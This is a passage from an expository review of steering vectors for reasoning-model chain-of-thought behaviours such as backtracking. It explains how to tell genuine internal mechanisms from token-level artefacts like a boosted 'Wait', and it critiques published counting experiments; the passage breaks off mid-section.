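# Steering vectors for chain-of-thought behaviours: telling internal mechanisms from token-level artefacts

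## What a steering vector is, and the ways it can change a reasoning trace

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model writes, to change its behaviour. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector. Researchers have built steering vectors for sentiment, refusal, flattery and many other traits, and since 2025 they have also built them for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One such vector makes the model backtrack more when added and less when subtracted. Backtracking means leaving the current line of reasoning to revise it or try another.

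The cause of this effect is much less clear than the effect itself. The vector might shift something inside the model that normally governs backtracking, such as an internal estimate of whether the current approach is working. Or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely, and a model that has written "Wait" usually goes on to reconsider something. Both explanations predict more backtracking, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model turns internal numbers into words.

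### From activations to words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector, often thousands of numbers long, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream therefore stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

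After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a row with the residual stream is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(score i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j)

The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought the model writes in this way on one problem.

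### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning is one way to turn it into a reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek did this. DeepSeek gave its base model questions with checkable answers, sampled 16 outputs for each question, and rewarded an output for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. Training then made the better-scoring outputs more likely. DeepSeek did not reward backtracking itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections. The word and the behaviour developed during the same training, which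 is a large part of why they are hard to separate now.

The other way is distillation, training a model to imitate another model's traces. DeepSeek did this with smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,000 traces from a Google model to make a strong reasoning model.

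Much of the steering work on backtracking uses DeepSeek's distilled models, which learn from text in which "Wait" tends to come just before a revision. A distilled model could learn to write "Wait" without acquiring whatever internal state led the larger model to write it. There is some sign of this when the training set is small. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on about 1,000 traces with one trained on about 800,000. Both used "wait" often, but in the model trained on fewer traces, the word lined up less well with the points where the right answer suddenly became probable.

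### Building the vector and adding it

The steering rule is one line:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and a is the steering strength. A negative a subtracts the vector. The later layers then run as usual on h′.

The commonest way of finding v is the difference of means. Researchers collect a contrast set, that is, examples with and without the behaviour, record the activations at the chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

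v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation of the comparison examples)

Pairs of text that differ only in the behaviour are hard to find in long reasoning traces, so *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) uses the full dataset as the comparison.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If the examples of backtracking average (3, 1) and all examples together average (1, 1), then

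v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The second number is the same in both averages, so it is 0 in their difference, v. This vector gives the direction in which backtracking examples differ from the rest. Adding v at strength 1 to an activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), and adding it at strength −1 gives (−1, 4).

Using all examples as the comparison, instead of only those without the behaviour, changes the length of v but not its direction, and adjusting a can make up for the change in length. Suppose a fifth of the examples show backtracking. For the overall average to be (1, 1), the other four fifths must average (0.5, 1). Subtracting that average instead would have given (2.5, 0), which points the same way as v and is a little longer.

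A more serious weakness is that the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including those the researcher did not intend to capture. If most backtracking sentences open with "Wait", then v may contain a component for doubt, a component for the word "Wait", or both, and the formula does not separate them.

A value of the strength a means little by itself, because activations differ in size between models and layers. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) therefore scales the added vector so that, at a strength of 1, it is as long as the activation it is added to. Too low a strength has no visible effect, and too high a strength makes the text incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as a grows without limit, the token scores stop depending on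 the prompt and approach the scores that the unembedding matrix gives to the normalised steering vector alone. When the same researchers steered models very hard towards "joy", the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At extreme strength, then, every steering vector just promotes certain words. If a model writes "Wait" over and over under heavy steering, this shows which word the vector promotes, but very little about what the vector does at a strength where the text still makes sense.

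### Where the method came from

The idea behind steering vectors is older than today's language models. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, trace it to image generators, where moving an internal point along a fixed direction changed a face's expression, and to a 2017 language model in which fixing the value of a single unit set the sentiment of the text. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for a language model by numerical optimisation, which required a new search for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed no search. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the result while the model continued some other text. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration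 of love. But a single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the vector at every position after the prompt. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al. 2024.) The studies of backtracking use most of this method.

### Three explanations of one observation

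Take the observation that adding v makes a model backtrack more. Because layers add to the residual stream and do not replace it, what reaches the unembedding matrix has a simple form, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues write out:

final residual stream = h + a·v + R(a)

The term a·v is the steering vector itself, which reaches the top of the model unchanged. R(a) is everything else, including any changes the vector causes in the later layers. An effect on backtracking can start in either term, and one that starts in R(a) could have two quite different explanations.

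**(a) The vector directly raises the score of "Wait".** Suppose a model has only two tokens, "Wait" and "So", with unembedding rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and no normalisation. An activation of (1, 1) gives "Wait" a score of 0.5 and "So" a score of 1, which softmax turns into a 38% chance of "Wait". Adding the steering vector v = (2, 0) changes the activation to (3, 1), which raises the score of "Wait" to 1.5 and its chance to 62%. This happens without any layer computing anything about the problem. If the row for "Wait" were (0, 0.5) instead, the same vector would leave its score unchanged. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix, a use of the logit lens, shows which tokens v promotes. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, call the direct boost the "trivial" explanation of a backtracking vector.

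**(b) Later layers turn the vector into a higher score for "Wait".** Some attention head or feed-forward network responds to v by writing a vector that points towards "Wait", although v itself does not. Work on a different behaviour shows part of how this could happen. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces how vectors that steer refusal act through a model's attention heads. Part of what a head does with such a vector is the same for every prompt. The head multiplies the vector by fixed matrices and adds the product to the residual stream. For some heads, this product, translated into tokens, gave consistent words across different steering methods. A backtracking vector could work in the same way. Applying the unembedding matrix to it at the layer where it is added would then show no link to "Wait", even though later layers use it to raise that token's score.

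**(c) The vector changes an upstream state, and backtracking follows as it normally would.** An upstream state is a quantity that the model computes and then uses to choose what to write. Suppose the first of our two numbers tracks how doubtful the current approach looks, and that later layers respond to a high value by favouring several continuations. These include "Wait", and might also include "Alternatively", a second calculation of the last step, or substituting the answer back into the original equation without announcing it. Steering raises the number, and later layers respond as they normally would to a high value. The state could also be something other than confidence, such as a count of failed attempts or a quantity with no good English name.

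In (a) and (b), the effect is a token-level artefact, meaning that certain words become more likely but the state that normally governs backtracking doesn't change. The two differ only in the route by which the vector makes those words more likely. It is harder to distinguish (b) from (c), because later layers produce the effect in both. They differ in whether the model also uses the quantity that the vector changes when it isn't being steered. If it does, that quantity should change before natural backtracking, and steering it should also produce the other features of backtracking, including those that don't involve a tell-tale word.

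Both explanations can be true of the same vector. Because the difference of means is an average, it may combine the token "Wait" with a representation of doubt. Different explanations may also hold for different vectors. Among the internal directions that Troitskii and colleagues tested for their influence on "wait", some produced only strings like "WaitWait...", while others made the model start over or write that it didn't know.

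### Why a word can change the reasoning that follows

It is tempting to think that a token-level artefact would be easy to spot, because the model would say "Wait" and then carry on as before. Sometimes it does. But a model's output is also its input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop:

next text = current text + M(current text)

where M is one complete run of the model, which yields one token. They compare it to a person at a whiteboard whose memory fails every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add a single word before the next lapse. Whatever is on the board shapes what comes next, no matter how it got there. If a vector puts "Wait" on the board for no good reason, the next run still starts from a text that contains "Wait", and training has taught the model what usually follows.

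Muennighoff and colleagues changed a reasoning trace without using a vector. Their model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. They blocked the stop and appended "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and got three. The same method raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems from 50% to 57%. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" helps in some cases and hurts in others, and that on most problems the answer barely changes. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) finds that blocking tokens such as "Wait" and "Hmm" shortens reasoning traces without much loss of usefulness.

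A steered model may backtrack, find a real mistake and reach a better answer even if the vector only inserted a word. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right from a count of backtracking or a gain in accuracy.

Steering also complicates the whiteboard picture, because the written tokens are no longer all that carries over from one forward pass to the next. In an unsteered model they are, since the model could recompute its earlier activations from them. When researchers add a vector at every position, later tokens also attend to the altered activations at earlier positions. The vector can then affect later reasoning through both the activations and the written tokens, and researchers have to separate the two channels before attributing an effect to either.

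### Why the distinction matters

One reason to distinguish these cases is to explain the behaviour. If (c) holds, the vector acts on part of the process that leads the model to backtrack, and researchers can look for the same direction in unsteered traces. If (a) holds, they have learned which direction goes with the word "Wait", which they could have read from the unembedding matrix. Ostermann and colleagues warn more generally that changing a behaviour does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning underneath it. Observing unsteered traces does not settle the question, because word and state vary together there. In one distilled model, Hwang and colleagues found that the average probability of "Wait" at the start of a paragraph was 15% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 26% in traces that ended in a wrong one. The balance between words that go with right answers and words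 that go with wrong ones also tracked the model's reported confidence. A vector built from such traces could pick up the word, the confidence or both.

Knowing whether a vector boosts particular tokens or shifts an upstream state would also help predict where it will fail. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism faded as steering proved not always reliable. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), effectiveness varies with the concept and the layer, and practitioners still choose layers by trial and error. A vector that boosts "Wait" should lose its effect when the sampler blocks that word, or when the model reasons in a language where revisions begin differently. A vector that shifts an upstream state should still work in both cases but fail in a model whose later layers don't use that state.

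Whether an operator can trust the vector as a control also depends on how it works. Suppose an operator adds a backtracking vector so that a model will double-check its work before a high-stakes action. If the vector acts on an upstream state, the extra checks should occur mostly where the model already had grounds for doubt. If it only inserts "Wait", they will occur wherever the word fits, and some won't check anything. Subtracting the vector is riskier. An operator who wants shorter traces might remove the words that signal doubt without removing the doubt, and the model would then look surer of its answer than it is to anyone reading the trace.

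## Experiments that steer a model and count the behaviour

Researchers usually test a steering vector by adding it while the model reasons and counting how often the behaviour appears. Venhoff and colleagues did this for several reasoning behaviours in three of DeepSeek's distilled models. The counts moved in the expected direction, but how much this result shows depends on how they built the vectors and who counted the behaviours.

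### How Venhoff and colleagues built their vectors

Before steering anything, they read 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought. They chose six labels for the parts of a trace: restating the task, deduction, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, stating uncertainty, and backtracking. GPT-4o then assigned the labels. Its instructions define backtracking in one line as the model deciding to change its approach.

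Venhoff and colleagues used these labels to compare five distilled models with five comparison models from the same Qwen and Llama families. Backtracking made up 4% of the distilled models' sentences and 1% of the comparison models' sentences, while stated uncertainty made up 9% and 2%. The distilled models also wrote about twice as much (27.6 sentences per response against 14.4), so they backtracked roughly once per response, compared with once in every seven responses for the comparison models. Deduction filled more than half the text in both groups. The steering tests did not include deduction or restating the task, because neither is specific to reasoning models.

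Venhoff and colleagues built the vectors from models' answers to 500 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in ten categories ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. Each model answered with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), up to 1,000 tokens. For each labelled passage, the researchers averaged the activations over the token before it and up to ten of the passage's own tokens. They then subtracted the average over the full dataset to get a candidate vector for every layer, and rescaled each vector to the length of an average activation.

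Of the tokens averaged, only the one before the passage comes before the model starts to backtrack. If some internal state leads the model to write "Wait", that state should be active there. The other activations come from after the model has started writing the passage, and in a passage of ten tokens they make up about nine tenths of the average. Venhoff and colleagues deliberately included both to capture the decision to backtrack as well as its execution. But the resulting vector could mostly represent that a backtracking sentence is already under way.

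### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

They still had to decide at which layer to add the vector. The thorough method is activation patching: run the model on a trace, change the activation at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the prediction of the next token moves. Doing this for every layer and every labelled passage in 500 traces would take a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity with a little calculus:

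estimated change in L ≈ u · g

L is a number that summarises the next-token prediction. Venhoff and colleagues base it on the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. u is the candidate vector, and g is the gradient, which lists how fast L changes as each number in the activation increases. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every layer.

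For the earlier two-number vector (2, 0), the estimate at a layer where g is (0.3, −0.1) is 2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.1) = 0.6. At a layer where g is (0.05, 0.4), the estimate is 0.1, because the prediction there is sensitive mainly to the second number, which is 0 in the vector. The absolute values of the real scores, averaged over all passages, peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, this led to the choice of layer 12 in the Llama-8B model, layer 17 in Qwen-1.5B and layer 29 in Qwen-14B.

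A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but the added vector has the same norm as the activation itself, so the scores are more useful for ranking layers than for predicting how strong the steering will be. They also do little to show which explanation of the steering effect is correct. A vector scores highly if it changes the next token's probabilities through any mechanism, and just before a backtracking passage the next token is often "Wait". If anything, the method favours layers where adding a vector strongly affects that opening word.

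The Llama model also had high scores in its first layers, which Venhoff and colleagues excluded. In these layers the residual stream is still close to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when the model reads it in. Candidate vectors from these layers had a high cosine similarity with the embeddings of individual tokens (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones). Qwen-14B showed no such pattern. Excluding the early layers was a sensible precaution against one artefact, a vector that is effectively a copy of a word the model has just read. Later layers can also produce an artefact by turning the vector into a higher score for "Wait", and the choice of layer does not prevent that.

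### What the counts showed

Venhoff and colleagues then tested each vector on 50 new tasks, adding it in one run and subtracting it in another. Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting them reduced it. This pattern was consistent across the models.

The size of the effect is harder to state because Venhoff and colleagues show it only in a bar chart, on an axis from 0 to 70% of sentences, with no values on the bars or in the text. If backtracking makes up about 4% of sentences before steering, subtracting the vector can remove at most four percentage points, or about one sentence per response. Over 50 tasks that is about 50 sentences, so a handful of wrong labels could matter, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that wasn't there. Adding the vector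 can change the count far more, so the increases are more informative than the decreases.

A bigger worry is that GPT-4o labelled both the sentences used to build the vector and the sentences produced under steering. Suppose it tends to label a sentence as backtracking because the sentence opens with "Wait". The contrast set would then consist largely of sentences that open with "Wait", and the vector would promote that opening. GPT-4o would then count the steered sentences as backtracking for the same reason, so the experiment would appear to succeed even if the model never reconsidered anything.

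The vector for adding knowledge is a useful comparison because no single word marks that behaviour. On a question about the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the steered Qwen-14B model listed the four suits and worked out that 39 cards are not hearts. It did neither without steering, and boosting one token is unlikely to produce both steps. But some of these facts follow the phrase "Let me start by recalling", and a model that has written those words will go on to recall something.

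### Using the vectors to shorten traces

Long traces cost money, and much of the checking in them changes nothing. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, try to remove that checking. They start from a difference of means between reflective and non-reflective positions, where reflection covers verifying, revising and backtracking. They then remove noise from the vector and take out the part that points along the average activation of both groups, which they treat as a rough stand-in for general reasoning. Their steering rule also differs from the usual one:

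h′ = h − (1 − α)(d · h)d

Here d is the cleaned direction, with length 1, and d · h is how much of d the activation h already contains. Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and α = 0 removes the whole component along d. The paper's standard setting of 0.7 removes 30% of it. An activation with no component along d stays unchanged, whereas ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

This cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and benchmark. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

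| Model | Benchmark | Change in reasoning tokens | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −21.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | −21.0% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | −6.6% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | −9.6% | 57.6% | 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −26.4% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | −15.8% | 65.2% | 63.1% |

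Accuracy fell in all six, by about one point on average. On GPQA-Diamond the drops amount to three or four questions, so each could be chance, but they are all in the same direction. Hu and colleagues also fixed their protocol in advance and ran it on 500 fresh mathematics problems. Token use fell by 21.0% and accuracy by 0.6 points, but the margin of error was too wide to show that the loss was within their one-point limit. Steering seems to have almost no effect on accuracy in mathematics and probably lowers it slightly in science.

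The ablations, which each leave out one part of the method, are more informative about steering in general. Without the step that removes the shared reasoning direction, traces on GPQA-Diamond became 43.4% shorter instead of 20.9%, and accuracy was 67.2% instead of 70.7%. The uncleaned vector apparently removed useful reasoning too. Applying the cleaned direction as a fixed shift made the traces 27.8% longer. The same direction can thus shorten or lengthen a trace depending on how researchers apply it, which makes its meaning harder to infer from the behaviour it produces.

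Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steer models directly towards shorter traces in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (later in the Findings of ACL 2026), whereas an earlier method, SEAL, dampens passages labelled as reflection or as a change of approach. For each of 50 problems, they paired the model's own trace with a terse solution by GPT-4o, written mostly in mathematical notation. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of the trace and at the last token of the solution. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, steering shortened the traces of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B by 67.4%, with accuracy 0.2 points higher. On MATH-500, it shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 50.7%, with accuracy 0.4 points higher.

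One of their pairs shows how many differences such a vector can combine. The model's trace for adding three polynomials is 603 tokens long, includes "wait" twice, and repeats the whole sum with the same result. GPT-4o's version is 251 tokens long and has less English, no second check and no "wait". It was also written by a different model. Steering along the vector could shorten a trace through any of these differences.

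Steering for length doesn't always work this well. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports tests of three other steering methods on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, with vectors built from the difference between each model's shortest and longest traces on GSM8K. All three shortened the traces, but the reductions mostly came with lower accuracy.

Even if steering shortens traces with little loss of accuracy, that result wouldn't show how the vector works. Blocking "Wait" and "Hmm" outright has a similar effect, as the previous section described, so the vector might only make those words less likely.

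### Counting words, asking a judge, checking the answer

Ward and colleagues use the simplest measure of backtracking:

b = (number of words that are "wait" or "hmm") / (number of words in the trace)

A 300-word trace with three backtracking words has b = 1%. The measure is easy to compute and reproduce, and Ward and colleagues found it acceptable for their purposes after comparing it with judgements by GPT-4o and by people. However, steering can make a model write these words more often without making it reconsider more often. A heavily steered model that writes only "Wait" scores 100% without reconsidering anything. The measure also misses corrections that use other words, so a model that writes "No, that should be 7" scores zero. The count needs a baseline too, because Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the activations makes the model write slightly more backtracking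 words.

A judge model reads whole sentences, so it can in principle catch a correction that has no marker word and dismiss a "Wait" that corrects nothing, but it may not do so in practice. Venhoff and colleagues print a labelled trace on the riddle about what has cities but no houses (a map). The model first suggests a city without residential buildings and adds that this doesn't fit perfectly. GPT-4o labels that sentence as testing an example. It labels the next sentence, which opens with "Wait, perhaps", as backtracking. Both labels are defensible, and one example proves little. Still, the backtracking label went to the sentence with the marker word, although the model had already dropped its idea in the sentence before. A simple check would be to delete every "Wait" before the judge sees the trace and count how many labels stay the same.

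The third option is to ignore the wording and test whether the model's answer changes after a supposed backtrack. Researchers cut the trace at several points and make the model answer immediately at each. This test is the closest to what people usually mean by reconsidering, but it takes many extra runs and works best on problems with short answers. It also misses real checks that confirm the answer, which are a large part of careful reasoning. Other researchers count how often a model proposes the same answer again, which catches some of those checks. Comparing only the final answers of steered and unsteered runs gives much weaker evidence, because almost any disturbance changes some of them.

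None of the three measures is enough alone. If a vector raises the word count and the judge's count but not the rate of changed answers, we should suspect that it mostly adds words. If all three rise, the model is at least doing something different after the word, though the word itself might still be the cause.

### A "wait" before the answer and a "wait" after it

Hwang and colleagues combine the word count with the answer check. They cut traces at successive points and, at each, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For a number with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits:

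P(answer) = P(first digit) × P(second digit given the first) × …

This probability tends to jump suddenly. To locate the jump, they compared the average probability over the four steps before each position with the average over the four steps after it, and took the position with the largest difference. A "wait" before the jump is a "rethink" wait, when the model is typically still exploring, and one after the jump is a "recall" wait, when the model has usually found the answer and is going over it again.

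They applied this to the two models from the previous section, one trained on about 1,000 traces and the other on about 800,000. The model with less training wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink waits and a similar number of recall waits. But a rethink wait in the model with more training was about four times as likely as one in the other model to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the right answer. The less trained model would have seemed more reflective on these problems if judged by a plain count of "wait".

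The results of blocking words associated with wrong answers ("Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" for the more trained model) support the same conclusion. Accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in the more trained model and rose from 70.2% to 71.2% in the less trained one.

The split only makes sense in traces that reach the right answer, because other traces have no jump to it. And because the jump is identified afterwards, "rethink" describes a word's position, not its effect. Hwang and colleagues call their analysis correlational and note that only interventions on individual uses of "wait" could show what effect each one has.

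A steering experiment could easily include this split. If a vector raises the model's doubt about its current approach, the extra waits should come mainly before the jump, while there is something to doubt. If the vector promotes the word, they should appear wherever the word fits, including long after the model has settled on an answer. Unsteered models also write many recall waits, so the steered ratio would have to be compared with the unsteered one. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor the studies on shortening traces split their counts this way.

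### The token limit

Reasoning models can run for a very long time, so researchers set a maximum number of tokens. A trace that reaches the maximum before giving an answer normally counts as wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore a product:

measured accuracy = (share of traces that finish) × (accuracy among those that finish)

Suppose an unsteered model attempts 100 problems, 20 traces hit the length limit, and 68 of the other 80 are right. With steering, traces are shorter, only 5 hit the limit, and 76 of the other 95 are right. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 76%, but accuracy among finished traces falls from 85% to 80%. Neither change shows whether steering made the reasoning better or worse, because more traces now finish and the extra ones probably come from harder problems. Researchers can address this by reporting how many traces hit the limit and rerunning both conditions with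 a limit high enough that few do.

This could matter for *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026), which amplifies the part of each activation that lies in a small set of directions shared by proofs in English and proofs in symbols. On PrOntoQA, a benchmark of artificial true-or-false logic problems, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 70.6% to 75.4%, with a limit of 1,024 tokens and missing answers counted as wrong. On average, traces that had been right without steering grew by 2.11 steps, while those that had been wrong shrank by 9.83.

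Fang and colleagues suggest that steering cuts off unproductive loops, and this fits one of their examples, in which the unsteered model repeats for many steps that it cannot conclude anything. But the gain is 24 problems out of 500, and a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so the whole gain could come from 48 looping traces that used to hit the limit and now end in a guess. Their accuracy table doesn't show how many traces did this. Any disturbance would also probably shorten the wrong traces somewhat, because that group contains most of the runaway traces and almost any change will break a few of the loops.

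Of the steering studies in this section, Hu and colleagues come closest to reporting a cut-off rate. They allow 32,768 tokens, several times the length of the average trace, and tabulate how often the model collapsed into repetition. In their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, this never happened at the standard setting. They also list the share of responses with no readable answer as a measure but don't tabulate it. It would have helped in interpreting QwQ-32B's score of 75.6% on MATH-500, which is oddly far below the 93.6% of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Azizi and colleagues mention that some of the longest responses exceeded their token budget but don't say how many in that passage. Venhoff and colleagues stop generation at 1,000 tokens but don't score answers, so the limit affects only which part of a long trace they count.

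The token limit can also distort average lengths. When Hu and colleagues removed the reflection component entirely on MATH-500, traces averaged 3,439 tokens, slightly more than the 3,292 when they removed 70% of it. At full removal, 1.1% of the traces collapsed. If each collapsed trace ran to the limit, together they added about 360 tokens to the average, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

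### What a count can establish

These experiments change only the activations and keep the model, the problem and the decoding settings the same, so if the share of backtracking sentences rises, the vector caused it. Adding the vector is therefore sufficient to change the text in a particular way. Because the tasks were new, the effect isn't limited to the examples used to compute the vector.

The experiment doesn't show how the vector changes the behaviour. All three explanations from the previous section predict more marker words, more sentences that a judge labels as backtracking, and some changed answers. Better counting would narrow down the explanations somewhat, but the experiment has no condition in which the marker word appears without the vector, or the vector acts without the word.

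Subtracting the vector also doesn't show that a model needs this direction when it backtracks on its own. In the earlier example with two tokens, subtracting (2, 0) from an activation of (3, 1) lowers the chance of "Wait" from 62% to 38%, by the same direct route by which adding it raised that chance. The method of Hu and colleagues comes closer to testing need, because it removes only what the activation already contains. When they removed the component entirely at 14 of 44 candidate layers, the traces on MATH-500 became 26.5% shorter. Length is a crude measure of reflection, and the other 30 layers could still supply the same signal. Even so, that figure is weak evidence that the model's rechecking depends on this one direction.

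## Checks on the examples from which a vector is built

Any unintended difference between the two halves of a contrast set can introduce an artefact into the steering vector built from it. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task as the usual unwanted differences between sets of prompts. The paper's vectors aim only to move a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank", yet its filters discarded about three quarters of the 500 candidate pairs generated for each pair of words.

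Matched pairs are much harder to get for backtracking, because researchers have to use whatever examples occur in the middle of a model's own traces. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, build one vector by comparing the last answer a model proposes in a trace with the answers it proposed earlier. A word such as "Wait" or "But" follows the earlier proposals at least half the time and the last one about 2% of the time or less. The last proposal also comes later in the trace. Unless the researchers match the examples for position, the vector could represent the decision to stop, the place in the trace or the next word.

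A vector can pick up a problem's difficulty simply because harder problems supply more of the reflective paragraphs. Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs on an easy problem, one of them reflective, and ten on a hard problem, five of them reflective, and that one number in the activations is 0 throughout the easy problem and 1 throughout the hard one. Averaged over both problems, that number is 5/6 for the reflective paragraphs and 5/14 for the others, so the vector gets a value of nearly 0.5 there, even though the two kinds of paragraph don't differ in that number within either problem. Subtracting within each problem first and then averaging the differences would remove the effect.

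### How SEAL picks its examples

SEAL, the method that dampens reflection and changes of approach, shows how these problems arise in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had models solve 1,000 training problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from, and split each trace into paragraphs. Keywords then sorted the paragraphs:

- A transition starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach".
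- A reflection starts with "Wait" or contains an expression such as "verify", "make sure" or "let me check".
- Everything else is execution, meaning ordinary step-by-step work.

The vector is a difference of means:

S = (average activation for execution) − (average activation for reflection and transition)

Chen and colleagues add S at every paragraph break, which pushes the model towards execution. Each average includes paragraphs of one kind from every problem, so the difficulty effect described above can apply. Chen and colleagues also found that, at the same level of difficulty, traces with wrong answers contain more reflections and transitions than traces with right ones. The reflective half of the contrast set therefore draws disproportionately on traces with wrong answers.

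The keywords used to sort the examples are a more obvious worry. Chen and colleagues tested how much the sorting rules matter by building one vector using the opening words alone and another using the phrases alone. On MATH-500, with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B, accuracy was 67.0% without steering, 78.0% with the opening-word vector, 75.6% with the phrase vector and 78.0% with both rules combined. They conclude that the rules needn't be exact if they capture the concept. But a paragraph that opens with "Wait" will often contain "let me check" as well, so the phrase vector isn't independent of the opening words. On this benchmark, sorting paragraphs by "Wait" and "Alternatively" alone gave the same gain as using both rules.

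The position in the paragraph where the activation is recorded also matters. Chen and colleagues record it at the paragraph's double line break. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which uses SEAL as a comparison method, places this line break at the end of the labelled paragraph. By then the model has already generated "Wait", as it had at most of the positions that Venhoff and colleagues averaged. Recording the activation just before the paragraph wouldn't keep the word out of the vector either, because the model predicts "Wait" from that activation.

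Most of the 11-point gain may have come from stopping the model from repeating itself. Chen and colleagues measured the gain with greedy decoding, under which a small model can get stuck in a loop. When they sampled tokens at random instead, the unsteered model scored 79.9%, higher than the steered model had scored with greedy decoding, and steering raised this to 81.6%.

They also tried lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". With greedy decoding this reached 76.6%, close to the vector's 78.0%. However, the penalised model wrote more reflections and transitions that used different words, while the steered model wrote fewer of those as well. The vector therefore does more than suppress one or two words, though it could still work by lowering the scores of many reflective words.

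### Regenerating from the same point

A keyword in a trace shows that the model wrote it once. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether it would do so again. They took traces by the same Qwen-1.5B model on 100 MATH training problems, in which SEAL's method found 541 reflections and transitions. For each of these points, they gave the model the text up to that point and sampled ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens. The stability score of a point is the share of continuations in which the behaviour appears again:

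s = (continuations with the behaviour) / 10

The score was zero at 292 of the 541 points (54%). Only 36 points reached 0.8, the threshold Zhuang and colleagues chose for a stable point, so the other 93.3% were unstable. The average score, which estimates the probability that the behaviour occurs at a labelled point, was 0.167. Ten samples give a rough estimate for any single point, with a standard error of up to 0.16, but they easily distinguish a point near 0 from one near 0.9.

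So most of SEAL's examples come from places where the model would usually have done something else. The activation at those points apparently did little to commit the model to reflecting. The model may still have been reflecting when it wrote "Wait" there, since behaviour with a probability of one in six may be genuine when it occurs.

### Why unlikely points weaken the vector

Zhuang and colleagues model the activation at a labelled point as a sum:

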